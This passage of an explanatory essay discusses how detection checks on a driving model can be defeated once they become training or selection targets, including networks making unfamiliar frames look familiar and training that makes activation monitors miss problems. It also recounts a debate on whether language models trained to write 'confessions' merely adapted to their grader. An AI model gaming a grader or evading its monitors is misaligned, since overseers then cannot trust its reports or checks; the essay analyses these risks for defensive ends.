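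The distance can be wrong, and people don't control everything that goes into it, but the objection doesn't show that the model chose the result. If engineers run 1,000 unfamiliar frames through the check and it accepts 170, 17% is a measured rate for that collection, regardless of what produced the features.

### When a check becomes a training target

Engineers sometimes use the result of a check to train the model. Outlier exposure and the energy penalty proposed by Liu and colleagues both do this deliberately, and both can improve detection. But a network can often satisfy a check in more than one way. Suppose training penalises the distance between each road frame and the nearest class mean. The network can reduce the penalty by representing pedestrians more consistently, or by representing umbrellas as if they were pedestrians. Either change would reduce the number of alarms. Tests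 on familiar frames might give the same results in both cases, so engineers would need unfamiliar frames to tell which change had occurred.

Selection can have a similar effect without any gradient. If a team trains 20 networks and keeps the one that triggers the fewest alarms on the road, it favours networks that make unfamiliar frames look familiar. People can also train a model so that checks on its internal activations miss what they should catch.

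The same question came up in an online discussion about training language models to write "confessions", reports on whether they had followed their instructions. The reports scored better after this training, but a critic suggested that the models might only have adapted to the language model that graded them. Gabriel Wu replied that almost all the test scenarios were unlike those in training, and that the graders received different instructions. The grader was told to judge the report's general accuracy during training, but in the tests it was told to judge whether the report suggested that the model had behaved badly in a particular way. These differences make it less likely that the models had only adapted to the grader, although two graders may still overlook the same false statements.

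The proposal with the trusted backup controller has a version of this problem, because it trains the model on variants of logged surprises. If the gate's alarms determine which frames are logged, the gate influences the next set of weights. After training on hundreds of umbrellas, the model may handle umbrellas well, and they will rightly count as familiar. But umbrella frames can then no longer be used to test how well the gate detects something new.
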